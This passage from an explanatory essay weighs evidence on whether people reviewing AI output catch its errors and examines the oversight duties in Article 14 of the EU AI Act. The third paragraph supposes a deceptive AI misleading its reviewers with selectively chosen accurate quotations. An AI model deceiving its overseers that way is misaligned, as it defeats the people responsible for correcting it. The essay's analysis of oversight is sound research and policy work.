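The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The hopeful view rests on arrangements that researchers designed and tested, while Green's concerns laws that require a human reviewer when nobody has tested the arrangement. Eight of the nine kinds of help that Jain and colleagues tested brought no significant improvement. An agency that chose one without a trial would probably have chosen one of those eight, and even the ninth would have needed retesting once the agency's staff gained experience.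 The best evidence for AI-assisted oversight therefore also supports Green's demand that agencies test it before using it.

Green's argument is weaker as a case against human review in general. If software replaces the reviewer, somebody still has to find out what the software misses. Anthropic could report its classifier's 89% figure only because people had decided which commands were dangerous. There is also little research on actual offices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on the subject is either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or general arguments. Controlled studies can show that a design is bad, but they are less reliable predictors of how well a trained official with enough time would do.

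The hopeful view has less evidence behind it for systems more capable than their reviewers. Nearly all of these experiments used questions with known answers so that researchers could score the reviewers. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. That advantage would shrink as models come to know everything the participants know. The AI in Jain and colleagues' study also wasn't trying to deceive anyone. A deceptive AI could use quotations, the most successful form of help, to mislead reviewers by choosing accurate ones that support a false conclusion and leaving out the rest.

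### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The best-known legal demand for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Ordinary library cataloging would probably fall outside it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements were postponed from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in those fields and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision as reasons for the change.

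The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. The evidence gives little reason to expect awareness alone to help much. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's weaknesses mostly became more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike. The same amendment weakened a separate duty on staff training, from ensuring that staff understand AI to taking measures to support their learning. This change matters little if employers would have met the old duty with just a page of warnings.

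Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border control and asylum. The second check will add little if the same lookalikes fool both people. "Separately" suggests the second person shouldn't know the first one's answer, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require this. Both people will also usually start from the match the system proposed.

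Green's objection applies most clearly to an omission in Article 14, which requires effective oversight but doesn't set a minimum catch rate or tell anyone to measure one. A company might try to comply with a clear screen, a training course and a stop button, and still have reviewers who miss most of the errors. Standards bodies or courts could read "effectively" more strictly and ask for results from seeded errors or blind samples. For AI agents, *READY or Not* (2026) similarly proposes that companies report how reliable a particular combination of people and AI is, how much review it needs and what it costs.

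Measuring how often reviewers catch errors would also help assign blame. Article 14 already gives some responsibility to the companies that build and use a system, but they could still blame the employee who didn't press the stop button. That would be much harder to argue if a company had found in its own tests that its reviewers catch one dangerous action in seven.
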